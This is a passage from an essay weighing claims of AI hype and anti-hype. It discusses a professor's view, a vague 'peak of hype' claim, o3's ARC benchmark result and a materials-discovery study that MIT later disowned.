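But opponents of a project also need to know what the technology can do. Workers who can show that a chatbot fails at half their tasks are in a stronger position when a manager threatens to replace them. The remedy also depends on how well the technology works. A court might order the government to stop relying on an inaccurate surveillance tool, while an accurate one raises the question of whether anyone should be allowed to use it.

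Bachman, a mathematics professor, has nearly the opposite complaint. He writes that in academic and artistic circles he hears far more calls to resist AI hype than hype itself. His college's administrators have not told anyone to adopt AI or lose their job, but his colleagues keep explaining, unprompted, why AI won't replace them. He accepts that people in business hear plenty of extravagant claims.

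His observation comes from his own surroundings and doesn't show that the warnings are mistaken. Books against hype are written for the general public as well as professors, and their readers may well work in the companies he exempts. His advice to ask who actually made the claim is still useful, particularly with general verdicts such as Coyne's that AI was "near the peak of hype" in January 2026. She defines the peak as the point where speculation most exceeds actual capabilities but measures neither, so nobody can tell whether the peak has passed.

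CFG makes a more substantial case that many dismissals underestimate AI. Its main example is the first ARC benchmark, which François Chollet had designed to resist AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it, above a human average of 64.2%, and Chollet said he needed to change his view of what AI could do. The result surprised sceptics, although the best systems at first did poorly on the benchmark's successor, ARC-AGI-2.

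CFG also cited a study in which scientists with AI supposedly discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the study's author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data. CFG could not have known this when it wrote, and its argument doesn't depend on this study. But the figure passed several of the usual checks, because it was precise, came from a famous university and seemed to come from a randomised introduction of AI at a real company.
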